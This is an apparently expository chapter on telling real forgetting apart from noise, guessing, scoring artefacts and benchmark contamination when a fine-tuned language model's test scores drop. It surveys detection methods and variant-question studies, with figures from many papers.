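Once the scores are stable, the next step is to see which questions changed. Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, as the share of all test questions that the model answered correctly before a training step and incorrectly after it. They define backward transfer, BT, as the share that went from wrong to right. The fall in the score is the difference between them:

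base score − tuned score = F − BT.

An eight-point drop on a 1,000-question test could mean that the model now gets 80 questions wrong that it used to get right, with no gains, or that it lost 280 and gained 200. The first pattern suggests that something specific has gone wrong. In the second, the model's answers are unstable, and it would be misleading to cite some of the 280 losses as proof of forgetting. Gains can also cancel out losses in the total score. When Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained further on code, the total scores showed little forgetting, but a question-by-question comparison showed a moderate amount.

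Many answers change even when scores don't fall. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 fine-tuned reasoning models with their base models, using greedy decoding. They left out AIME because it has too few questions. Averaged over three tests, the questions that the base model got right and the tuned model got wrong made up between 6.1% and 16.0% of all questions, depending on the model. As shares of the base model's correct answers, these figures would be higher. Most of the tuned models still scored better overall.

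One of them, Still-1.5B, scored almost the same on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, before tuning (48.3%) and after (48.4%). Yet 8.6% of the questions went from right to wrong, more than one in six of those the base model had solved, so about 8.7% must have gone from wrong to right. With slightly fewer gains, the same losses would have shown up as a drop in the score, and a reader could have blamed it on forgetting, an alignment tax or lost memorized answers.

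Flips like these don't show that the model lost the ability to solve those problems. Even with greedy decoding, a small change in the weights can change an early token, and with it the rest of the solution. Li and colleagues trained three models, saved eight versions of each along the way, and saw answers switch back and forth. After GRPO, the final version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.7% of OlympiadBench, but 58.7% of the problems were solved by at least one saved version. A team with access to intermediate versions can compare two saved shortly before the end of training. If they differ on 8% of the questions, a similar number of flips between the base and final models is unremarkable.

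A better measure is how often a model solves each question over many attempts. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, used this to follow models through reinforcement learning. For each question they recorded the success rate at the start, the best rate at any point they tested, and the current rate. They call the average rise from the start to the best rate the attained gain, and the average fall from the best rate to the current one the unrecovered loss. The change in the score is then

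net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

For Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, leaving a net gain of 10.7. Only 6.5% of the problems improved without any detectable decline along the way. The best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which can exaggerate both the gain and the loss but doesn't affect the difference between them.

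Noise can't explain all of the loss, because the loss depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they mixed the model's earlier correct solutions back into the training, the unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and the final score rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on correct solutions collected during reinforcement learning, either in their original order or shuffled. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's unrecovered loss on programming problems was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with the shuffled order.

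These models therefore did lose the ability to solve some problems, but the base model couldn't necessarily solve those problems, because unrecovered loss includes problems that a model learned to solve during reinforcement learning and then stopped solving. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the lost solutions were memorized. For diagnosing a drop, their method is most useful on individual questions. If the base model solved a question in 15 of 16 attempts and the tuned model solved it in only one, the change is almost certainly real, but a fall from nine to seven is very weak evidence of a real change.

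### Allowing for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, luck causes some of the flips. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many from their assumption that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. With k options, a guessing model gets one question right for every k − 1 it gets wrong. A model with accuracy a therefore has a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of lucky guesses. They then estimate the flips due to chance as

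chance losses = (1 − base score)/(k − 1) × (1 − tuned score)

chance gains = (1 − base score) × (1 − tuned score)/(k − 1).

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. The base model gets 20% of the questions wrong, so it would have guessed correctly on about another 6.7%. The tuned model gets 30% wrong, so it would miss 30% of those lucky guesses, or 2% of the test. In the other direction, the tuned model would have lucky guesses on 10% of the questions, and the base model would miss 20% of those, also 2% of the test. The formula therefore predicts two points of chance flips each way.

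If the model actually lost 14% of the questions and gained 4%, the corrected figures are 12% and 2%. The difference is still ten points. Because the formulas always give the same number for losses and gains, the correction cannot explain away a drop. It only estimates how much of the change in both directions was luck. (Harmon and colleagues set negative results to zero, which can make the corrected figures differ by less than the drop.)

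Two points may be too low. A question the base model has to guess is probably one the tuned model has to guess too, but the formula treats it as no harder for the tuned model than any other. If a model scores 70% and fine-tuning hasn't changed it, the know-or-guess assumption implies that it doesn't know 40% of the answers. If it guesses afresh on those questions, each has a ¼ × ¾ chance of going from right to wrong, so the model will lose 7.5% of the whole test and gain 7.5%. The formula predicts only 3% each way, so the other 4.5% would be wrongly counted as forgetting. But real models often favour the same wrong option every time, which produces fewer flips than fresh guesses would. Scoring the base model twice with different sampling seeds gives a more direct estimate of how often its answers change by chance.

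Li and colleagues didn't correct for guessing, which matters a great deal for their results because one of their three tests, GPQA-Diamond, is a set of very hard science questions with four options. They report that the 13 models lost an average of 14.8% of the questions on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 7.8% on OlympiadBench and 6.0% on MATH-500, where a guess rarely succeeds. Still-1.5B lost 17.2% of the questions on GPQA-Diamond, while its score went from 35.4% to 34.8%. The formula predicts a 14% loss from luck, and fresh guesses on every question the base model didn't know would give about 16%, so guessing could account for nearly all of the apparent forgetting.

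The same problem affects the paper's largest figure for forgetting. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.3% on GPQA-Diamond, about what random guessing would give. For 81.4% of the questions, at least one saved version of the model had answered correctly, so the paper counts the difference, 56.1% of the test, as forgotten during training. But eight rounds of random guessing would get 90% of the questions right at least once. The losses on the two maths tests are better evidence that the model gains and then loses real solutions.

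### Reading the lost answers

Counts can't show why an answer became wrong. When Harmon and colleagues read answers from models that seemed to have forgotten a lot, they repeatedly found that the models had ignored the required format or failed to follow the instructions. The models were supposed to give the letter of the chosen option on a final line. The OpenCodeReasoner models, tuned for reasoning about programming, often gave a number when the options were numbers, so the scoring program didn't find a letter. Some other programming models put their answers inside Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

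Changing the prompt confirmed part of this. Models with further training on code appeared to forget a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few solved examples. The researchers describe what they read but don't count how many lost answers each fault explained, so their work doesn't show what share of the forgetting is an artefact. They suspect that many gains have a similar cause, because instruction tuning can raise a score by teaching a model to answer in the expected way without giving it new knowledge.

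The GSM8K collapse mentioned earlier shows why reading the answers matters. After training on medical exam questions, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. *Spectral Unforgetting* doesn't explain the drop or print any of the answers, but its other results make a total loss of arithmetic very unlikely. The same model's score on the much harder MATH-500 only halved, from 53.2% to 26.4%, and its scores on several multiple-choice tests rose, including MMLU, from 60.4% to 75.5%.

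The scoring method could explain the drop. Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning in a separate section before it answers, and the researchers removed that section before scoring. If the medical training had led the model to leave its final number in the reasoning, a correct answer would have counted as wrong. The model may also have learned from the four-option medical questions to reply with a letter. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning section, fell only from 72.2% to 70.6% on GSM8K after the same training. But Qwen3.5-4B still scored 85.3% after training on a different set of four-option questions, so neither the question type nor the removal of the reasoning is enough to explain the drop.

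Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models brought the GSM8K score back to 85.9% and kept the medical gains. This does not prove that the tuned model could still do the arithmetic, because half of each averaged weight came from the base model, which could have supplied the missing skill. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would probably settle the question. Until someone publishes them, a fault in format or scoring is the most likely but unproven explanation for much of the collapse.

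The reader should check answers to the gained questions as well as the lost ones, because the base model may also have lost marks for its format. Suppose the maths test in the opening example has 1,000 questions, and the tuned model lost 130 and gained 50, so its score fell from 78% to 70%. The reader finds that 40 of the tuned model's answers to the lost questions are correct but in a form the scoring program missed. The same is true of the base model's answers to 10 of the gained questions. After correction, the base model has 790 right and the tuned model 740, so the drop is five points instead of eight. The program may also have missed correct answers to questions that both models apparently failed, so it is better to fix the program and rescore every answer. It also helps if the reader doesn't know which model wrote each answer.

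Some of the fine-tuned model's new wrong answers will be refusals, or will be unreadable or unfinished, and these don't show that it has lost a skill. Others will contain a plain mistake, such as a wrong second step in a problem that the base model solved correctly. If the model makes such mistakes consistently across repeated attempts at a problem, the drop on that problem is real, but the model may only have lost a memorized answer. A memorized solution can include all the working, so the base model's answer may look like careful reasoning even if it was recited, as it was in the models heavily contaminated with MATH.

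## Second check: whether the base model had seen the test

If the drop remains after the scoring checks, the next step is to look for signs that the base model saw the test during training. The method depends mostly on what the developer makes available. A few developers publish their training data. Many more publish a model's weights, which anyone can use to calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text. Some companies offer only the model's written output.

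| Access | Method | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for shared wording or reworded copies | Each question |
| Written output | Have the model complete questions or continue the test | Each question |
| Token probabilities | Measure how familiar a question looks | Each question, unreliably |
| Token probabilities | Shuffle the questions, or add examples from the same test | The whole test |
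| Scores of several models | Look for a score that is too high to fit | The whole test |
| Internal states | Measure how the model responds to altered questions | Each question, unreliably |

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen question the model saw above a randomly chosen one it didn't see. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

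### Searching the training data

The simplest search flags a test question if it shares an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, with the training data. GPT-3's developers set n to 13, while GPT-4's developers looked for matching strings of 50 characters. The search gives a false alarm when a question quotes a well-known passage that the training data contains for other reasons.

Exact copies should be easy to find this way, but some get through. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the RL data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers had tried to filter test questions out of their data, and have since fixed the error.

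Reworded copies of test questions nearly always get past developers' filters. For example, one MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The matching training document is a Python function that does the same job under another name, with almost no wording in common. Spiesberger and colleagues collected many such pairs and ran several developers' filters on them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

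To find the pairs, the researchers computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, for every test question and every training document they searched. They took the 0.1% of documents closest to each question, and a language model then judged up to 100 of these from each of five parts of the training data. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in all. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight high-end processors. The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the CodeForces problems.

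The MBPP figure is secure, since about 40% of the close matches were real duplicates. The CodeForces figure depends more on the judge. The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. They had a stronger model review the accepted pairs, but with up to 500 pairs per problem, a remaining error rate of 0.3% would still give about three-quarters of the problems a false duplicate. A sample of 190 is too small to rule out a rate that low. However, the closest document was a duplicate for 28% of the problems, far more than errors of this size would produce. The researchers consider the CodeForces figure too low, because the judge missed many real duplicates and a search beyond the 100 closest documents would probably find more.

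Their definition of a duplicate is also broad, covering any document with the same task as the test question or a wider task that includes it. MBPP's tasks are elementary, so almost any large collection of Python code will contain most of them. A model that learns to flatten lists from that code has arguably learned to program rather than memorized the test.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a test and scored it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning questions about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, whether the copies were exact or reworded. Documents that only resembled the questions made little difference. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on the copied questions but only to 49% on the others, while reworded copies raised both halves to about 54%. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies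 barely helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered scores by almost nine points. The copies included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may explain part of the gain on questions that had no copy.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 or 11 points higher on the other half than the same models tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap came from the model tuned on clean data getting worse late in training.

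These gains make a drop harder to diagnose. The model may have learned how to handle that benchmark's particular kind of question, which would help even on questions it never saw and so couldn't have memorized. This ability seems narrower than general skill. On a second test of similar reasoning, training on MuSR copies didn't raise Olmo 3's score (though the model did so badly there that a small gain would be hard to see), and one of the other models, Qwen3-8B, improved only modestly. Later fine-tuning could presumably weaken this ability, and the score would then fall both on questions with copies and on questions without them.

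### Having the model write out the test

When the training data isn't available, the most direct evidence of memorization is a model reproducing test material that wasn't in its prompt. Wu and colleagues gave three models the first 60% of each question from six maths tests and had them continue the text, using greedy decoding and no chat template. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model reproduced the missing part exactly.

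| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The MATH-500 results are very hard to explain unless the Qwen models had seen the questions. The models completed none of the questions in the two tests from 2025, which came out after Qwen2.5. But they also completed almost nothing from Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test's age is a poor guide to whether a model has seen it.

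The result depends on how much of the question the model gets. With 80% shown, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions and 5% of those in LiveMathBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well or slightly better. Some endings are short enough to guess, and running the same procedure on a new test shows how often guesses succeed. With 40% shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions, against 0.6% for Llama.

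Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama got 2.4%. This doesn't prove that Qwen had memorized the answers, because it may have known the questions and solved them. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It evidently knew the question, because it supplied the rest, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It then wrote a full solution and reached the correct answer, 7.

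The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, described earlier, is stricter because the prompt contains no part of the questions the model goes on to write. A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces its full wording, options and reference answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorized 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one problem. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base had memorized 74%, and the other two models 9% and 7%.

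A match this complete is rarely an accident, except on WinoGrande. Its sentences come in pairs that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one can write the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test, including the two with few matches on other tests.

A bigger problem is that the check can miss memorized material. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which contains the same problems as HumanEval with more tests and different reference solutions. Someone who checked only HumanEval+ would have concluded that the model had memorized little of the material. None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 questions, which could also be a miss.

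Tests of software agents allow a similar check, because they often grade by rules that the agent never receives. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had models list their instructions for 66 tasks from one such test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. For 34 of the tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed a rule that occurred only in the hidden grading code. The earlier Kimi-K3 did so for six. A person has to read these cases, because an automatic judge picked them out and some of the rules are guessable. In one case, the hidden rules were the vocal ranges for a four-part choral piece, which any music textbook gives.

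### Measuring how familiar a question looks

With access to token probabilities, a reader can test a question without having the model write anything. Researchers call this membership inference: working out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The best-known score for language models is Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It relies on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, while a familiar text contains fewer. The procedure is to calculate the log-probability of every token in the question, keep the k% with the lowest values, and average them:

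Min-K%(x) = (1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the tokens kept and N is their number. With k at 20, the score for a 50-token question depends on its ten least probable tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero means a more familiar text, and the user flags questions that score above some threshold. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used Min-K% to check its own test data, prints this rule the wrong way round. Anyone who copied it would flag the unfamiliar questions and clear the familiar ones.

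The paper that introduced Min-K% reported a 7.4% higher AUC than the best earlier method, and found that detection improved with larger models and longer texts. Later results are much less encouraging. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) includes a comparison on five open models of up to 20 billion parameters, in which Min-K% averaged about 0.62 on the shortest texts and 0.58 on the longest (the figures appear to be AUCs). Paraphrasing the texts lowered these to 0.58 and 0.55.

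Common words are probable whether or not the model has seen the text. Min-K% therefore tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). Many grade-school maths problems fit that description. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for how probable the alternatives to each token were, but it needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which closed models don't provide. It did no better overall in the 2026 comparison.

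Even methods that use far more compute have limited accuracy. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tests one of the strongest, LiRA, which compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. On models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Methods that avoid reference models need less compute but were brittle, and some did little better than chance. These experiments used ordinary web text, which a model may see only once. Membership inference may work better on heavily leaked tests, since a question with dozens of copies on the web should be easier to detect, but it still isn't reliable enough to decide whether a model saw a particular question.

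### Testing the whole set at once

Weak signals from individual questions can add up to a clear result for the whole test. Oren and colleagues proposed a method of combining them in 2023, based on the order of the questions. As *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the method compares the model's loss on the questions in their published order with its loss on the same questions shuffled. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was never trained on the file, that order is no more likely than any random shuffle to have the lowest loss. The chance that it would have a lower loss than all of 99 random shuffles is then one in 100.

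Models sometimes learn the order of a test's questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, wrote out HumanEval problems one after another in file order. But the method will miss questions that entered the training data separately or in another order. It can also give a false alarm if the test's questions are sorted by topic or difficulty.

Zawalski and colleagues' own method, CoDeC, tests how the model responds to other examples from the same test. For each question, the user calculates the average log-probability of its tokens, puts one or more other questions from the test in front of it, and calculates the average again. Examples usually help with an unfamiliar test, because they show the model what to expect. With a memorized test they add little and can interfere with recall. The score is the share of questions for which the examples made the model less confident:

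CoDeC score = (number of questions with Δ < 0) / (number of questions),

where Δ is the average log-probability with the examples minus the average without them. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen data sets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole data sets, not single questions. The comparison was fairly easy because most of the seen sets were large parts of pre-training collections, such as scientific articles, while the unseen ones were newer and often of a different kind. The result doesn't show how well CoDeC would detect a few copies of a benchmark in trillions of tokens. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on various data sets, and CoDeC's score rose above 90% every time.

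Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen sets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially if their questions have little in common, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same test. A high score doesn't prove that the model saw the test questions themselves, because training on related or reworded data also raises it. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen.

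ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, compares a model's scores, rather than its probabilities, with those of reference models. Suppose several reference models score 60% on a similar but less exposed test and about 65% on the public one. If another model scores 60% on the similar test but 78% on the public one, its public score is about 13 points higher than expected, which suggests inflation. This comparison is closer to measuring how much the score is inflated than evidence of exposure is. But the result depends on the choice of reference models, since if they had all memorized the public test too, the model's score would not look unusual.

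### Why to test both models

The base model is the more important one to test, because fine-tuning can only erase memorized answers if the base model had memorized some. But testing it alone can miss a leak. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, planted questions barely affected the base models' scores but gave the models an advantage again after clean fine-tuning. An auditor who looked only at the base models' scores would have missed the leak. The experiment didn't include any detectors, so it doesn't show whether a completion test or CoDeC would have found it. The fine-tuning data may also contain test questions, which could raise the tuned model's score and hide part of a real loss.

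Token probabilities are an even less reliable sign that a model has seen a question after RL. Min-K% detects text that pre-training or SFT has made more probable, but RL doesn't train the model to reproduce fixed texts, so a question the model saw only during RL may not become more probable.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models. They included some questions from four tests in the RL data and tried to identify them afterwards. Min-K%, Min-K%++ and perplexity (a measure based on loss) had average AUCs of 0.42 to 0.53, so they were useless. The researchers' own method, Self-Critique, has the model answer a question, then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. At each token of both answers, it records the entropy, which is higher when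 the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. The score is

cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer).

A high score means that the model followed much the same reasoning path twice, even though it was prompted to take a different one. RL tends to produce this behaviour on questions where it has rewarded the model's answers. Self-Critique's average AUCs were 0.70 and 0.64, which are better than chance but too low to establish whether a particular question was contaminated. It worked better on GSM8K questions that showed less sign of exposure in pre-training, so earlier contamination apparently makes contamination from RL harder to detect.

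*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal states. It blanks out key information in a question and in similar questions, then measures how those states change at every layer. Its AUCs on three RL-trained models were 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54. Each figure comes from only 30 seen and 30 unseen questions, so its standard error is roughly 0.06 to 0.08, and only the 0.80 is clearly better than guessing.

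On the same models, Min-K% had AUCs of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.50. An AUC far below 0.5 means the unseen questions usually scored as more familiar than the seen ones, perhaps because the two groups came from different sources. Perplexity reached 0.73 on one model and 0.68 on another, so probabilities can still help identify seen questions after RL, but a user wouldn't know in advance whether to trust them. A Min-K% score therefore can't rule out that a model trained with RL has seen the test, and this also applies to a base model that someone else already tuned with RL.

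Other methods can also mislead when used on tuned models. CoDeC will probably give a high score to any model tuned on a benchmark's own training questions, even if the test questions never leaked. A chat model given half a question may ask for the rest instead of completing it. So if the base model can complete a question and the tuned model can't, the tuned model may have forgotten the text, or it may just no longer continue documents it is given. Giving both models the same solved examples, without the chat template, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

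### What a positive or negative result means

Evidence that a base model saw the test doesn't prove that its score is inflated. Olmo 3's training data contained a semantic duplicate of every MBPP question, yet the model scored only 46% on MBPP before Spiesberger and colleagues tuned it further. A memorized answer doesn't raise the score if the model doesn't use it, as BERT often didn't, or if the model could have worked out the answer without having seen it.

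A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because every method misses some contamination. Several negative results from different methods make heavy contamination less likely, especially if the same methods detect it in a model known to have seen the test. They can't rule out faint traces like those that fine-tuning brought back in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models.

### Flagging individual questions

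Working out how much of a drop comes from forgotten answers and how much from lost skill requires a list of the questions the base model had probably memorized. CoDeC, ConStat and the order test can't provide that list because they give a single result for the whole benchmark.

Min-K% and LaRA score each question, but they make too many errors to produce a reliable list of seen questions. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions, LaRA caught 46% of the seen ones on its best model. On a 1,000-question test of which the model had seen 100, that would mean 46 correct flags and 45 false ones. Min-K% caught between 3% and 7% at the same threshold, about as many as random flagging would.

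That leaves searches of the training data and tests in which the model writes out the questions. If the data is public, the reader can flag exact copies first, then use embeddings to find reworded ones, and have a person check a sample of the matches. A copy in the data shows exposure but not memorization, so it is worth running the completion test on those questions too. If the data isn't public, the reader can:

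1. Give the base model 60% of each question, then 40%, and record exact matches.
2. Run the continuation test several times with different solved examples, and record every complete match.
3. Repeat both procedures on a similar test written after the base model's training, to see how often matches occur by chance.
4. Repeat them on the tuned model and keep those results in a separate column.

The list should show which method flagged each question and whether the model reproduced the answer as well as the wording. A separate doubtful group should hold questions with short, guessable endings, questions with near-duplicates in the same test, and near misses, such as a completion that differs by one word. The unflagged group will still contain some memorized questions, so labelling it "clean" could lead to mistakes later. It is best to finish the list before looking at which questions flipped,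 because a reader who knows that the tuned model now gets a question wrong is more likely to accept a doubtful match as real.

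## Third check: scoring both models on altered and new questions

Even with proof that the base model saw a test, we don't know how much of a later drop comes from lost memorized answers. A more direct check is to score both models on a variant test, with questions that need the same skill but that neither model should have memorized. Suppose the score on the original test falls from 78% to 70% after fine-tuning. The variant score should fall by a similar amount if fine-tuning made the model worse at maths, but hardly change if fine-tuning only disturbed memorized answers. The excess drop is the fall on the original test minus the fall on the variant.

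The variant doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the original, because the check compares how far scores fall on each version after fine-tuning. A fall from 65% to 57% on a somewhat harder variant would still point to lost skill. But a base model that scores 5% on the variant can't lose eight points there, and one that scores 99% could lose some skill before its score moved.

### Four ways to make a variant

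The table shows an invented word problem and the four kinds of variant.

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 26 |
| Reworded | Each of a baker's 12 trays holds 8 rolls. After customers buy 70 of them, how many rolls does she still have? | 26 |
| Changed numbers | A baker fills 14 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 55 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 29 |
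| Newly written | Tom earns $11 an hour and works for 7 hours. How many more dollars does he need to buy a $95 bicycle? | 18 |
| Dated | (From a workbook first published after the models' training data ends.) A 52-seat bus makes 3 trips and carries 141 passengers in total. How many seats stay empty? | 15 |

Rewording a question prevents a model from recalling the answer only if its recall depends on the exact text. A model that recognizes the reworded problem can still answer 26 from memory.

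Changing the numbers in a question makes the memorized answer wrong, but a memorized method still works. This variant tests whether a model can carry out the working or only recall the final answer. A model that answers 26 to the changed question has probably recalled the original.

With a newly written question, the model can't rely on a memorized method for that particular problem either. The same is true of questions dated after both models' training data ends, and these don't need to have been kept secret. Checking the base model's cutoff alone isn't enough, since fine-tuning data is often newer.

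### Results with changed questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Rules in each template kept the questions sensible, for example by requiring divisions to come out whole. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 altered sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. These models are long out of date, but researchers still argue about the result.

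The argument is mostly about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact and tested whether the average score on the 50 changed sets differed from it. But a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences they found are not significant under that test. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-examined 20 open models and also found that many of the drops were statistically weak. It attributed part of the drops to biases in the data set. GSM-Symbolic is still useful as a source of questions, but its 2024 scores are weak evidence that any particular model had memorized GSM8K.

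*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Twelve PhD students wrote them and checked one another's work. The simple version has a new answer but uses the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method. All 18 models tested scored much lower on the hard version, but this is weak evidence of memorization because those problems are harder.

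The simple version is more useful, because 164 of the 279 problems came from MATH's training questions and 115 from its test questions. MetaMath-13B, whose developers had built its tuning data from the training questions of MATH and GSM8K, gives the clearest result:

| Source of the problem | Original | Simple change |
|---|---|---|
| MATH training questions | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| MATH test questions | 5.2% | 7.8% |

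The model's score fell sharply after small changes to the problems, but only on problems it had almost certainly studied. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a milder version of this pattern. Its score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test problems. Most of the 18 models scored about the same on the original and changed test problems.

Huang and colleagues also read some of the wrong answers to the hard version. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version adds a condition on their order, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. After reading 20 errors, the researchers attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization.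 Counting these errors would also help diagnose a drop after fine-tuning. If the base model often gives the original answer to a changed question and the tuned model rarely does, fine-tuning has probably weakened the memorized answer.

The newer *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) changes the numbers in contest problems from AIME and the easier AMC, with up to five versions of each problem. Its headline result is that the scores of models tuned with RL fell by an average of 48% to 73% relative to the original scores, under a strict rule that gives credit only if the model solves every version. A model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time, so strict scores would fall steeply even without memorization. The average over all versions is the fair comparison with an ordinary score. By that measure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 36.9% on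 the 2023 AMC problems to 22.7% on the changed ones. This model could finish 42% of a set of AMC questions word for word in the completion test described earlier, so memorization is a likely cause of much of the gap.

### Results with new questions

The most careful set of new questions is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built it to match GSM8K and describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on it. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps, without help from a chatbot. A second person then solved the problem without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers then discarded 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

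They then tested the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new question 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.
- Two language models trained before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both. This is weak evidence, because one of them, GPT-2 XL, got less than 1% right on either test.

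In 2024, the largest gap between the two tests was eight points, for Yi-6B-Chat (43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k). The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B assigned that text the lowest probability of any model examined and its Instruct version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.

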